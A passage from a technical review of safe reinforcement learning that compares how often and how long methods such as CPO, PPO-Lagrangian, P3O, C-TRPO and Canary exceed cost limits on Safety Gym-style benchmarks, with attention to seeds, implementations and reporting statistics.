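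| Method | PointGoal1: cost rate | PointGoal1: EMCC | PointCircle1: cost rate | PointCircle1: EMCC | Hopper: cost rate | Hopper: EMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CPO | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SAC with a barrier | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
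| WCSAC | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The on-policy methods are safer on every task when measured by cost rate. When measured by EMCC, SAC-Lagrangian is the safest of the five methods on PointGoal1 and PointCircle1, although it has the highest cost rate on PointCircle1. It enters unsafe areas more often but leaves them sooner. On Hopper, the on-policy methods are safer by both measures.

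The comparison favours the off-policy methods, though, because their rollouts contain one episode each, while the on-policy rollouts contain ten, or 20 on PointCircle1. The highest value among ten episodes will usually exceed the value of a single one. If the episodes were independent, averaging the worst tenth of rollouts would score an on-policy method with ten-episode rollouts on roughly its worst 1% of episodes, and an off-policy method on its worst 10%. This difference may explain part of SAC-Lagrangian's advantage. The Hopper result is more convincing, because the off-policy methods did worse there despite the easier test. All of these figures average only three seeds.

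For the two on-policy methods, EMCC mostly fell during training, so their longest violations came early. The exception was PointGoal1, where neither method improved. The off-policy methods showed no clear trend, and on Hopper two of them had longer violations at the end of training than at the beginning.

Dividing cost by episode length helps on tasks like Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls. A robot that falls after 100 steps can be unsafe in a quarter of them and still meet a cost limit of 25. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC with a barrier, but only because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

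An unsafe policy can still have a low EMCC. In Circle2D, the reward is highest at the centre of a forbidden circle, episodes last at most 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On one of the harder levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last third of training, at 0.18. It had learned a short route straight through the forbidden area, which took nine steps and violated the limit in practically every episode. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

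### Whole training runs in recent studies

Eckel and colleagues reviewed four earlier benchmarks and found that all of them report the final policy's cost, but only Safety Gym and GUARD also report a cost rate, which is measured over the whole training run. One of the other two covers offline learning, in which the agent trains on recorded data. More studies have since measured violations throughout training. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of planning problems from operations research, plots them for eight algorithms.

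For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues calculate the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, cost − 25) / 25

The metric is cost regret spread over the length of the run, and a value of 1 means an average overshoot of 25. The results cover four methods on the eight level-1 tasks, with ten seeds.

On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods ended within the limit, but all except FOCOPS, which barely learned the task, had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. On Point Push and Point Circle, every method violated the limit noticeably. On two other tasks none of them ever did, but unconstrained PPO also ended within the limit on both, so the limit was easy to meet.

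P3O had strong final results and learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it also had the most violation during training on every task except Point Circle. PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version ended with similar results, but the PID version had less violation during training on every task where either method had any. This benefit of damping the multiplier would not show up in a table of final costs.

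*CSPO* measures the share of training epochs in which the average cost is over the limit, and how many epochs each violation lasts. The frequency measure leaves out the first 30% of training, which is when Eckel and colleagues mostly found the longest violations for on-policy methods. It therefore shows how well a method stays within the limit after it has had time to learn, but gives little information about the total harm. Although CSPO is designed to recover quickly, its violations on three velocity tasks lasted 2 to 4 epochs on average where cost responded weakly to changes in the policy, and 5 to 7 where it responded strongly.

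### Does it matter if training happens in a simulator?

All of these violations took place in simulators, where they harmed nobody. Ray and colleagues accept that unsafe exploration in a simulator is usually not a concern, and that simulators made most of reinforcement learning's successes possible. If the designer tests the finished policy thoroughly and discards the earlier ones, only the finished policy can hurt anyone. On this view, P3O's record in CRAX is good, because its violations used up only computing time.

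Faster simulation has strengthened this reply. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full evaluation of hundreds of training runs in two weeks on a single GPU, and estimate that the same evaluation in Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. Even Chow and colleagues, who want every policy during training to be safe, transferred policies to a real robot in one experiment.

Violations during training matter when the agent learns on real equipment or among real people. Ray and colleagues expected such training to become more common, because some problems have no simulator or only ones that are too inaccurate. They thought this especially likely where AI systems interact with people, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. Violations also matter when engineers train a policy in simulation and then fine-tune it on a physical robot, since each unsafe step may damage the robot or injure somebody.

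Engineers can't use the published cost rates to estimate how much damage fine-tuning will cause. The rates come from agents that started with untrained networks, while a robot being fine-tuned can already move and perhaps avoid hazards. Ray and colleagues proposed two more relevant tests. One changes the safety requirements and measures how quickly the agent adapts. The other changes the task and checks whether the agent forgets how to be safe.

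Tomilin and colleagues ran a similar experiment but compared only the final policies. They trained an agent with unconstrained PPO, then continued with safe algorithms on the hardest level of each task. On the reaching task, every method except FOCOPS ended over the limit. Learning the task first and adding safety later may therefore be a poor plan for a physical robot, at least on some tasks.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, physical systems often still need safeguards both during and after training, and a Lagrangian method should not be mistaken for a hard safety filter, which checks individual actions and overrides the dangerous ones.

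*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines learning with a safeguard of this kind. The agent starts with a policy already known to be safe, in addition to the one it is learning. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the safe policy took over. Before this sum reaches the limit, the agent hands control to the safe policy for the rest of the episode. With high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit throughout learning, provided that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound. The method needs a safe policy before training begins, which the agents in Safety Gym didn't have.

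## How much do seeds, settings and implementations change the violation rate?

Several groups have trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same four navigation tasks with the same cost limit of 25. On none of the four do their results agree about whether it stays within the limit. These are its average final costs per episode:

| Code | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 | CarGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
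| SafePO | 37.5 | 33.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| OpenAI's Safety Gym code | 19.3 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| OmniSafe | 25.8 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 55.5 |
| OmniSafe, as run for *CSPO* | 22.0 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 25.8 |

Ji and colleagues produced the first two rows, and the third comes from OmniSafe's benchmark page. The last row, from *CSPO*, averages only the middle half of the results. (That paper doesn't give the task level, but the rewards on its Goal tasks fit level 1.)

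The rows differ in seeds, code, and settings such as training length. Any of these can change whether a method violates the limit of 25 when its cost is close to that limit, as it usually is for Lagrangian methods. Larger patterns are more consistent, especially CPO's failure on navigation tasks.

### Return-cost frontiers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of these effects, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first version, from October 2025, covered four navigation tasks, and a revision in March 2026 added four velocity tasks. On each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also tested gradient ascent, PID and a well-chosen fixed multiplier at each of two cost limits. They used ten seeds per configuration, which makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.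 The whole study would have taken 148 days on one 16-core computer.

A small fixed multiplier gives a policy with high reward and high cost, and a larger one lowers both. Plotting the average return (the total reward of an episode) against the average cost for all 25 fixed multipliers gives the return-cost frontier, a curve that shows how much reward is available at each level of cost. The steeper the curve, the more reward is lost when the cost limit is tightened slightly. Spoor and colleagues call a limit on a steep part of the curve restrictive.

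On the Hopper velocity task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter between about 25 and 300, and then steep again. On PointButton1, the slope hardly changes. Spoor and colleagues used these shapes to recommend cost limits for each task, some on a steep part of the curve and some on a flatter part. The next table lists their recommendations and the reward from gradient ascent at the two limits they tested (10 and 25 for navigation tasks, 25 and 400 for velocity tasks).

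| Task | Reward at the lower limit | Reward at the higher limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 6.6 | 22.8 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,683 | 1,683 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d velocity | 3,128 | 3,400 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,746 | 2,940 | 5, 400 |
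| Ant velocity | 3,387 | 2,727 | 5, 400 |

The customary limit of 25 isn't among the recommended limits for any task. It is very tight on PointButton1, where even 50 counts as restrictive, and fairly loose on PointCircle1, where gradient ascent lost nothing when the limit fell to 10. On Hopper, reward levels off at a limit of 25. Raising the limit to 400 let the cost rise from 25 to 358 without any gain in reward. Meeting a limit of 25 is therefore much harder on PointButton1 than on PointCircle1.

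Spoor and colleagues also compare slopes between the two families of tasks and conclude that the constraint is more restrictive on velocity tasks. This conclusion is less convincing because a slope is reward per unit of cost, and rewards run into the thousands on velocity tasks but stay below 50 on navigation tasks. The velocity curves would look steeper in any case. They accept that scale explains the difference and add that a steep slope doesn't make a task harder to learn.

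The frontier also depends on the algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1 with five seeds, SAC produced a less favourable curve than PPO.

### Gradient ascent and PID at different limits

The eight tasks with two limits each make 16 settings. Judged by mean cost over the last 5% of training, gradient ascent met the limit in 12 of them and PID in 9:

| Cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID |
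|---|---|---|---|
| 10, navigation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 25, navigation | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 25, velocity | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 400, velocity | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 9 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

At the customary limit of 25, PID passed five times and gradient ascent four, so a study that used only this limit would have favoured PID. At the other limits, gradient ascent passed eight times and PID four. All four of gradient ascent's failures came at the limit of 25, with costs of 25.4, 25.5, 26.7 and 27.8, so slightly different runs could easily have reversed some of them.

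PID missed the limit by more. On PointGoal1 its final cost was 30.8 with a limit of 25 and 27.5 with a limit of 10, so tightening the limit by 15 lowered the cost by only about 3. This is probably because the gains were so low that the multiplier could hardly respond to a change in the limit. Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. Under the update rule as they write it, raising the multiplier from its starting value of 1 to 2 takes an accumulated excess of about 10,000, for example 10 over the limit for 1,000 updates, and the whole run has only 1,750 updates.

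They chose these gains as the most common practical configuration and list testing no others as a limitation. The result is a reason for caution about PID with those gains, but it is weak evidence about damping in general. The main results are also limited to PPO.

The fixed multiplier was no safer, although Spoor and colleagues had picked it for each task and limit from the curves they had measured. They had rescaled the cost gradient so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight on every task. The best value still varied from task to task, so differences in reward scale can't be the only reason multipliers are hard to choose. A value that looked right on the smoothed curve often missed the intended cost. On PointCircle1, the multiplier chosen for a cost of 25 produced a cost of 4.8.

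The 2025 version reported that gradient ascent sometimes beats the best fixed multiplier, because the agent learns along a different path when the penalty changes during training. The revised figures for a cost limit of 25 support this only weakly. On PointButton1, gradient ascent earned a return of 5.6 compared with 3.8 for the fixed multiplier, but its cost was nearly twice as high, at 26.7 compared with 14.1.

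### When the average complies and half the runs do not

PID passes on PointButton1 because its mean cost over ten seeds is 24.85, just under the limit of 25, but the standard deviation across seeds is 8.39. Each seed's figure already averages about 1,750 episodes, so random differences between layouts should nearly cancel out. Even if single episodes had a standard deviation of 50, that would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.2 between seeds. Most of the 8.39 must therefore come from differences between training runs with identical settings.

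Spoor and colleagues offer the curves of individual seeds only on request, so a reader has to estimate how many runs exceeded the limit. If costs are roughly normal across seeds, the limit lies (25 − 24.85)/8.39 = 0.02 standard deviations above the mean, and 49% of runs exceed it. For 95% of runs to comply with the same spread, the mean would have to be

25 − 1.645 × 8.39 = 11.2

Even this target is uncertain, because ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 5.8 to 15.3, so the required mean could be anywhere from 15 down to zero.

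The same calculation for other passes at the limit of 25 gives:

| Task and update | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Estimated share of runs over 25 | Mean needed for 95% to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1, PID | 24.9 | 8.4 | 49% | 11.2 |
| Hopper, gradient ascent | 24.5 | 6.2 | 47% | 14.8 |
| Walker2d, gradient ascent | 22.6 | 5.6 | 34% | 15.8 |
| PointCircle1, gradient ascent | 19.9 | 7.7 | 26% | 12.3 |
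| Ant, PID | 18.6 | 7.6 | 20% | 12.5 |
| PointPush1, PID | 20.4 | 3.3 | 8% | 19.6 |

All six count as satisfying the constraint, and in none of them would 95% of runs do so.

The mean can also favour the method with the worse bad runs. On PointButton1, gradient ascent fails the test with a mean cost of 26.7, but its standard deviation is only 2.3. By the normal estimate, 77% of its runs exceed the limit, compared with 49% for PID. However, the worst 5% of runs would have costs above about 39 under PID and about 31 under gradient ascent. PID's average excess is also larger, at 3.3 compared with 2.0. Someone who will train and deploy a single policy may well prefer gradient ascent, even though it fails the test.

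Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. How much reward they would lose by doing so depends on the frontier between reward and cost. On PointButton1, gradient ascent with a limit of 10 had a mean cost of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so practically every run would meet a requirement of 25. But its reward was only 0.5, less than a tenth of its reward with a limit of 25. On PointCircle1, the stricter limit did not reduce reward.

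Another response is to train many policies and keep a good one. If half of all runs comply, at least one of ten will do so 99.9% of the time, and in a simulator the other nine use only computing time. The engineer has to test the chosen policy on new episodes, because the lowest measured cost out of ten is probably partly due to luck. When the agent trains on a real machine, the discarded runs will already have caused damage during training.

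A normal curve describes some results poorly, mostly on velocity tasks. With a fixed multiplier and a limit of 400, the HalfCheetah policies had a mean cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Seven runs with a cost near zero and three near 950 would produce about the same figures. Such a split would fit a task in which a robot exceeds the speed limit either almost always or almost never. On the Ant task with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier gave a mean cost of 0.5 and a mean reward of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697. At least one run must have failed badly, since gradient ascent gave a mean reward of 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23.

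### Two kinds of spread

A "±" after a cost may describe variation between training runs, between episodes, or both. For PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, OmniSafe reports 25.8 ± 35.0, while Spoor and colleagues report 25.5 ± 0.6 for the same algorithm from the same library. The means are close, but OmniSafe's spread is about 60 times as large.

OmniSafe's benchmark script uses five seeds, and the caption of its table for unconstrained algorithms describes ten "assessment iterations" across several seeds. The table of safe algorithms doesn't define its spread, but it most likely combines variation between seeds with variation between single test episodes. On a navigation task, the layout of one episode can affect the result far more than the seed. Treating 35.0 as the spread between seeds would make training on PointGoal1 look very unreliable, but ten longer runs ended within about a unit of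 each other.

Spoor and colleagues' figure is an average over the last 5% of a run, which covers nearly 90 successive policies, so it hides any oscillation from one policy to the next. An engineer who deploys the last policy may get one whose cost is further from the limit than the average suggests.

### The same algorithm in different code bases

Ji and colleagues checked their SafePO library by comparing four of its algorithms with other implementations on four navigation and six velocity tasks. Those implementations came from OpenAI's original code, the independent library RL-Safety-Algorithms, and the FOCOPS inventors' own code. The table shows how many of the ten tasks each version finished within the limit of 25, and on how many tasks the choice of code changed whether a version met the limit.

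| Method | SafePO | OpenAI | RL-Safety-Algorithms | FOCOPS inventors | Tasks where the answer depends on the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 8 | – | 8 |
| CPO | 6 | 3 | 5 | – | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | – | – | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | – | – | 6 | 2 |

TRPO-Lagrangian looks the least reproducible, but comparing three versions of it gave more chances for the results to differ, and many of its costs are so close to the limit that a small difference can decide whether it violates the constraint. On CarGoal1, the costs were 1.09, 1.04 and 0.91 times the limit. Ji and colleagues used only three seeds, so differences of this size may come from the seeds rather than the code.

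Other gaps between implementations are too large to dismiss. On CarButton1, FOCOPS ended at 1.21 times the cost limit in SafePO and 6.02 times in its inventors' code, or about 30 and 150 unsafe steps per episode. The inventors' version also earned 53% of PPO's reward, compared with 4% for SafePO's. It had higher reward and cost on all four navigation tasks. The two versions seem to settle on different trade-offs between reward and cost, although both are called FOCOPS and use the same limit. Each passed on six tasks, so the number of passes doesn't show this difference.

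On the Humanoid velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.38 times the limit in SafePO, 0.79 times in RL-Safety-Algorithms and 0.01 times in OpenAI's code. The agent trained with OpenAI's code earned only 5% of PPO's reward, so it had barely learned to run. The SafePO and RL-Safety-Algorithms agents earned 72% and 71%, and one bad run could explain the whole difference in their costs.

CPO exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in all three code bases, by between 10% and 265%. In the more recent runs for *CSPO*, it was over the limit on three of the same four tasks and at 25.0 on PointButton. The finding that CPO tends to exceed the limit on these tasks is about as well established as anything in this literature. The size of the excess is less certain, because in the *CSPO* runs it was never more than about a third of the limit.

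Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the alternatives, based on the ratio of average reward to average cost. This ratio doesn't measure constraint satisfaction, because it keeps improving as cost falls further below the limit, and a low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian scored higher in SafePO than in RL-Safety-Algorithms (0.51 versus 0.46) but met the limit on fewer tasks (five versus eight).

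These problems also occur outside safe reinforcement learning. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), a case study of PPO and TRPO, builds on a 2017 paper by Henderson and colleagues about brittle algorithms and results that are hard to reproduce. Describing an algorithm as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier also leaves many details open. For their PID experiments, Stooke and colleagues gave PPO a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, and smoothed the noisy proportional and derivative terms. Spoor and colleagues used an ordinary network with two 512-unit layers, and Ray and colleagues used two 256-unit layers.

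### Learning rates and starting values

*CSPO* tests PPO-Lagrangian with four starting values of the multiplier and four values of its learning rate, the step size η. A high starting value often made the policy too cautious, while a low one could lead to long violations or oscillating cost. Changing the learning rate changed the size of the oscillations. The paper's new method was less sensitive to both settings. The paper reports these results as training curves, without a violation rate for each setting, and the researchers had an incentive to show weaknesses in a competing method. But the pattern agrees with the theory of the multiplier as an integral controller.

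The policy's own learning rate matters too, and the best value depends on the multiplier. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) tested this on CarRun, a task from Bullet-Safety-Gym, in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was fixed at 1, but worse when it was fixed at 5.

The reason lies in the objective, which is reward minus λ times cost. A bound on how quickly its gradient can change as the policy moves is

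L(λ) = L_R + λ·L_C

where L_R and L_C are the corresponding bounds for reward and cost. As λ grows, the gradient can change direction over a shorter distance, so a step of the same length is more likely to overshoot. Under simplifying assumptions, Chen and colleagues derive a best learning rate of 1/(2L(λ)), and a second version that falls with the square of L(λ). One assumption is that the objective is strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped, which they admit is generally false in reinforcement learning.

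Estimating these bounds would take too much computation, so in practice they set the rate to

learning rate = H₁ / (λ + H₂)

With H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the learning rate falls from 0.00033 when the multiplier λ is zero to 0.000125 when it is 5. Stooke and colleagues address much of the same problem by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ.

Chen and colleagues tested how robust this is by multiplying a constant learning rate of 0.00025 by factors from 0.2 to 4. They scaled H₁ and its counterpart in the squared rule by the same factors, and ran each setting five times on CarRun with a cost limit of 10.

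| Factor | Constant rate: cost | Inverse rule: cost | Inverse-square rule: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.32 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| 1.6 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 3.2 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 7.7 |

With a constant rate, the mean cost ranges from 1.3 to 15.2 and meets the limit at five of the eight factors. At a factor of 2.4, the unrounded mean is 10.02, just over the limit of 10. Cost falls at both ends of the range, so there is no simple trend. A very low rate may leave the agent too slow to earn much reward, and the reward at a factor of 0.2 was 22% lower than at a factor of 1. The low cost at the highest rate is harder to explain, because the reward there was close to the best.

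The adaptive rules made reward steadier, cutting the standard deviation of the average reward across the eight factors from 41 to about 15, but they didn't reduce violations. The inverse rule met the limit at four factors and the inverse-square rule at five, and all three columns average between 9 and 11.

Much of the up-and-down variation in the table is probably noise. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 5 and 11, so the average of five runs has a standard error of roughly 2 to 5. A cost of 12.5 at one learning rate and 9.2 at another may not reflect any difference between the rates. The gap between 15.2 and 1.3 is about four standard errors and is most likely real. For the same reason, researchers who tune settings with few seeds may simply pick the setting that had the luckiest runs.

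### How many seeds does a claim need?

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One common claim is that a method rarely breaks its cost limit, meaning that few training runs end with a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. If the true share of such runs is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. So when none of the n runs ends over the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

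| Seeds, none over the limit | Violation rate still plausible | Studies with this many seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Zhao and colleagues |
| 3 | 63% | Ray and colleagues, Ji and colleagues |
| 5 | 45% | *CSPO*, Wagner and colleagues |
| 10 | 26% | Spoor and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues |
| 59 | 5% | None of these |

Even after ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be a quarter. Showing that it is at most 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs with only one failure. Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours per run, so 59 such runs would take three and a half days on a 16-core computer. This is feasible for one method on one task, and faster simulators reduce the time further.

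The more runs vary, the more seeds it takes to estimate an average. On PointButton1, estimating the mean cost to within 2 takes fewer than ten runs for gradient ascent, which has a standard deviation of 2.3, but nearly 70 for PID. If the true gap between their means is the observed 1.9, detecting it would take about 170 runs of each.

Each run's average cost also has to be measured accurately. In Kim and Oh's experiments, the cost of single episodes had a standard deviation of 23 for CPO with the Point robot. With that much variation, it takes about 500 test episodes to estimate a policy's average cost to within 2. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 episodes, which would give a margin of about 4.

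*CSPO* reports the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results, with a 95% interval found by resampling the five seeds. The interquartile mean works well for comparing typical performance because one odd run can't dominate it, but it is the wrong summary for safety because it can hide the runs with the highest costs. If four runs end with a cost of 1 and a fifth with 294, the mean is about 60 and the interquartile mean is 1. Resampling doesn't fix this, since it never produces a run worse than the worst of the five.

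Claims about violation rates should be based on the share of runs over the limit, with a confidence interval, and the cost of the worst run. Readers could calculate both if papers published every run's final cost. For a study like Spoor and colleagues', that would mean only ten numbers for each combination of task, method and cost limit. Papers should report the spread between episodes in a separate column. Results at two or more cost limits would also help, because the ranking of gradient ascent and PID reversed when the limit changed.

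## Do newer trust-region and penalty methods violate less?

Some newer methods violate constraints much less than older ones on velocity tasks. On navigation tasks, where CPO most often exceeds the limit, the improvements are small or are supported by only one paper. For example, Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO, a 2025 method whose idealised version can never leave the set of safe policies. Its cost regret was 74% below CPO's over four velocity tasks but only 5% below over four navigation tasks.

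### Projections and penalties

PCPO splits CPO's update into a TRPO step and a projection onto the policies predicted to meet the limit, so it can improve reward and reduce cost in the same update, whereas CPO's recovery step ignores reward. But PCPO relies on the same noisy predictions as CPO, and its worst-case bound is identical when the starting policy is safe. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.5 times less violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward, based on five runs per task on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks. In later comparisons, PCPO met the limit on 9 of 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, one more than CPO, and on 1 of 8 in OmniSafe, where CPO met it on none.

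FOCOPS fits its network to an ideal new policy, given by

new probability of action a ∝ old probability × exp((A − νA_C)/λ)

A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, λ is a fixed setting and ν is the weight on cost. FOCOPS updates ν the way a Lagrangian method updates its multiplier, so it should have the same delay. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) show in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that CPO's bound holds for the ideal policy, but the fitted network only approximates that policy. They claim better performance than CPO on simulated robots while approximately satisfying the constraints. In later tests, FOCOPS met the limit on 7 of 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and 1 of 8 in OmniSafe, about as many as CPO.

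CUP, introduced in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), combines a projection like PCPO's with a learned multiplier. It met the limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and 1 of 8 in OmniSafe. Ji and Dai worked on both CUP and Safety-Gymnasium, so the Safety-Gymnasium result isn't independent.

P3O drops the learned multiplier and minimises

−(predicted reward) + κ·max(0, predicted cost − d)

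where d is the cost limit and κ is a penalty weight that the designer sets. The penalty acts at full strength as soon as the predicted cost passes the limit, with no running total to build up. If κ is large enough, this problem has the same solution as the constrained one, but a large κ also amplifies errors in the cost gradient, as *CSPO* points out. In CRAX, P3O ended within the limit on all 15 locomotion and reaching combinations but only 2 of 9 navigation ones.

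### A trust region that stops at the limit

C-TRPO keeps TRPO's update and changes how it measures the distance between policies. Let a be the room left under the limit by the current policy, d − J_C(π_k), and let x be the room left by the new one. The distance becomes

average KL divergence + β·[φ(a) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(a − x)]

where φ is a convex function whose slope becomes infinitely steep at zero, and β sets the strength of the added term. With φ(x) = x log x, which Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, the bracket simplifies to

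a·log(a/x) + x − a

If the current policy is 10 below the limit and β = 1, a new policy that is 5 below adds 1.9 to the distance, and one that is 1 below adds 14. The added distance grows without bound as the new policy approaches the limit. The trust region allows only policies within a finite distance δ, so an exact update from a safe policy always produces another safe policy. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps stays safe throughout training and converges to the best safe policy.

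The practical algorithm can't use this distance, because x depends on the cost of a policy that nobody has run. C-TRPO substitutes a − u for x, where u is the rise in cost predicted from the cost advantage, and swaps the roles of the old and new policies. The bracket becomes

u − (a − u)·log(a/(a − u))

This version of the term is bounded. If the predicted rise uses up all the remaining room, so that u = a, the term equals a. The algorithm rejects any policy predicted to go over the limit, but it can accept one predicted to land exactly on the limit when βa is smaller than δ. The term is still useful because the same rise adds more to it as the room shrinks. A predicted rise of 1 adds 0.03 when the room is 20 and 0.31 when it is 2, so steps towards the limit get shorter, unlike CPO's.

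Both a and u are estimated from a batch of episodes, so estimation error can still push a policy over the limit. The worst-case bound for the practical update has the same form as CPO's, with a somewhat smaller δ. Once the estimated cost is over the limit, a is negative and the new distance is undefined. C-TRPO then reduces cost inside an ordinary trust region until the policy's cost falls to 80% of the limit. A freshly initialised network may well start over the limit, and the safety proof does not cover this recovery stage.

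Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine other methods for 10 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, keeping C-TRPO's settings the same throughout. Each regret column below shows each method's total cost regret over four tasks, divided by CPO's total. The reward column averages each method's reward relative to CPO's.

| Method | Tasks ending at 25 or below (of 8) | Velocity: regret | Velocity: reward | Navigation: regret |
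|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C-TRPO | 5 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| PCPO | 5 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| P3O | 6 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.92 |
| CUP | 3 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 3.21 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 2.03 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 2.77 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 5 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.74 |

C-TRPO had much lower regret than CPO on the velocity tasks overall, with almost no loss of reward. Its regret was 105 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,142 for CPO, and 244 on Ant, compared with 1,324. Humanoid was an exception, with 186 for C-TRPO and 117 for CPO. On PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton, the two methods' regrets were within 4% of each other, and both methods ended over the cost limit on all three tasks, where C-TRPO's final costs were 29.6, 27.1 and 36.8. Almost all of C-TRPO's reduction in regret on the navigation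 tasks came from RacecarCircle, where reward depends on driving in a circle rather than on reaching goals among hazards.

TRPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on the most tasks but had about twice CPO's regret on velocity tasks. PPO with a PID multiplier had the lowest navigation regret, partly because it did little of the task. On PointGoal it earned a reward of 6.1, compared with 20.9 for C-TRPO.

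P3O beat C-TRPO on velocity tasks, earning about the same reward with a sixth of the regret. This is hard to reconcile with its poor record during training in CRAX. Milosevic and colleagues measured zero regret for P3O on Humanoid Velocity, whereas its average overshoot in CRAX exceeded the limit itself. A fixed penalty may be strong relative to the rewards in one suite but weak relative to those in another, which would explain the difference, though nobody has tested this.

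These figures are interquartile means over five seeds, so the worst run on each task counts for little.

### Constraining the probability of a bad episode

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, first released in January 2026 and revised in September, replaces the limit on average cost with a limit on how often an episode may go over d. Its method, called Canary, requires

P(C > d) ≤ ε

where C is the cost of one episode. Counting the bad episodes is an unreliable way to enforce this when ε is small. With ε = 0.02 and 30 episodes per batch, a policy exactly at the target would produce no bad episode in 55% of batches. Canary works instead from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episodic cost, to which every episode contributes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a mean below d:

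P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²)

Requiring the right side to be at most ε gives

μ + σ·√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d

At ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean could be at most 30. If costs followed a normal distribution, a mean of 79 would be low enough.

Computing the variance requires the expected square of the total cost, which isn't a sum of ordinary step costs. Canary makes it a sum by replacing each step's cost c with c² + 2yc, where y is the total cost so far in the episode, and adding y to the agent's observations. For example, two steps that cost 1 each get new costs of 1 and 3, which add up to 2². Canary then makes a CPO update with two constraints, one on the Cantelli expression and one that keeps the mean total cost at or below d. When no update in the trust region can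 satisfy both, it lowers the mean first and then the Cantelli expression.

The paper extends CPO's worst-case bound to this update. The bound contains 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for cost. The experiments set γ to 1, which makes the bound infinite.

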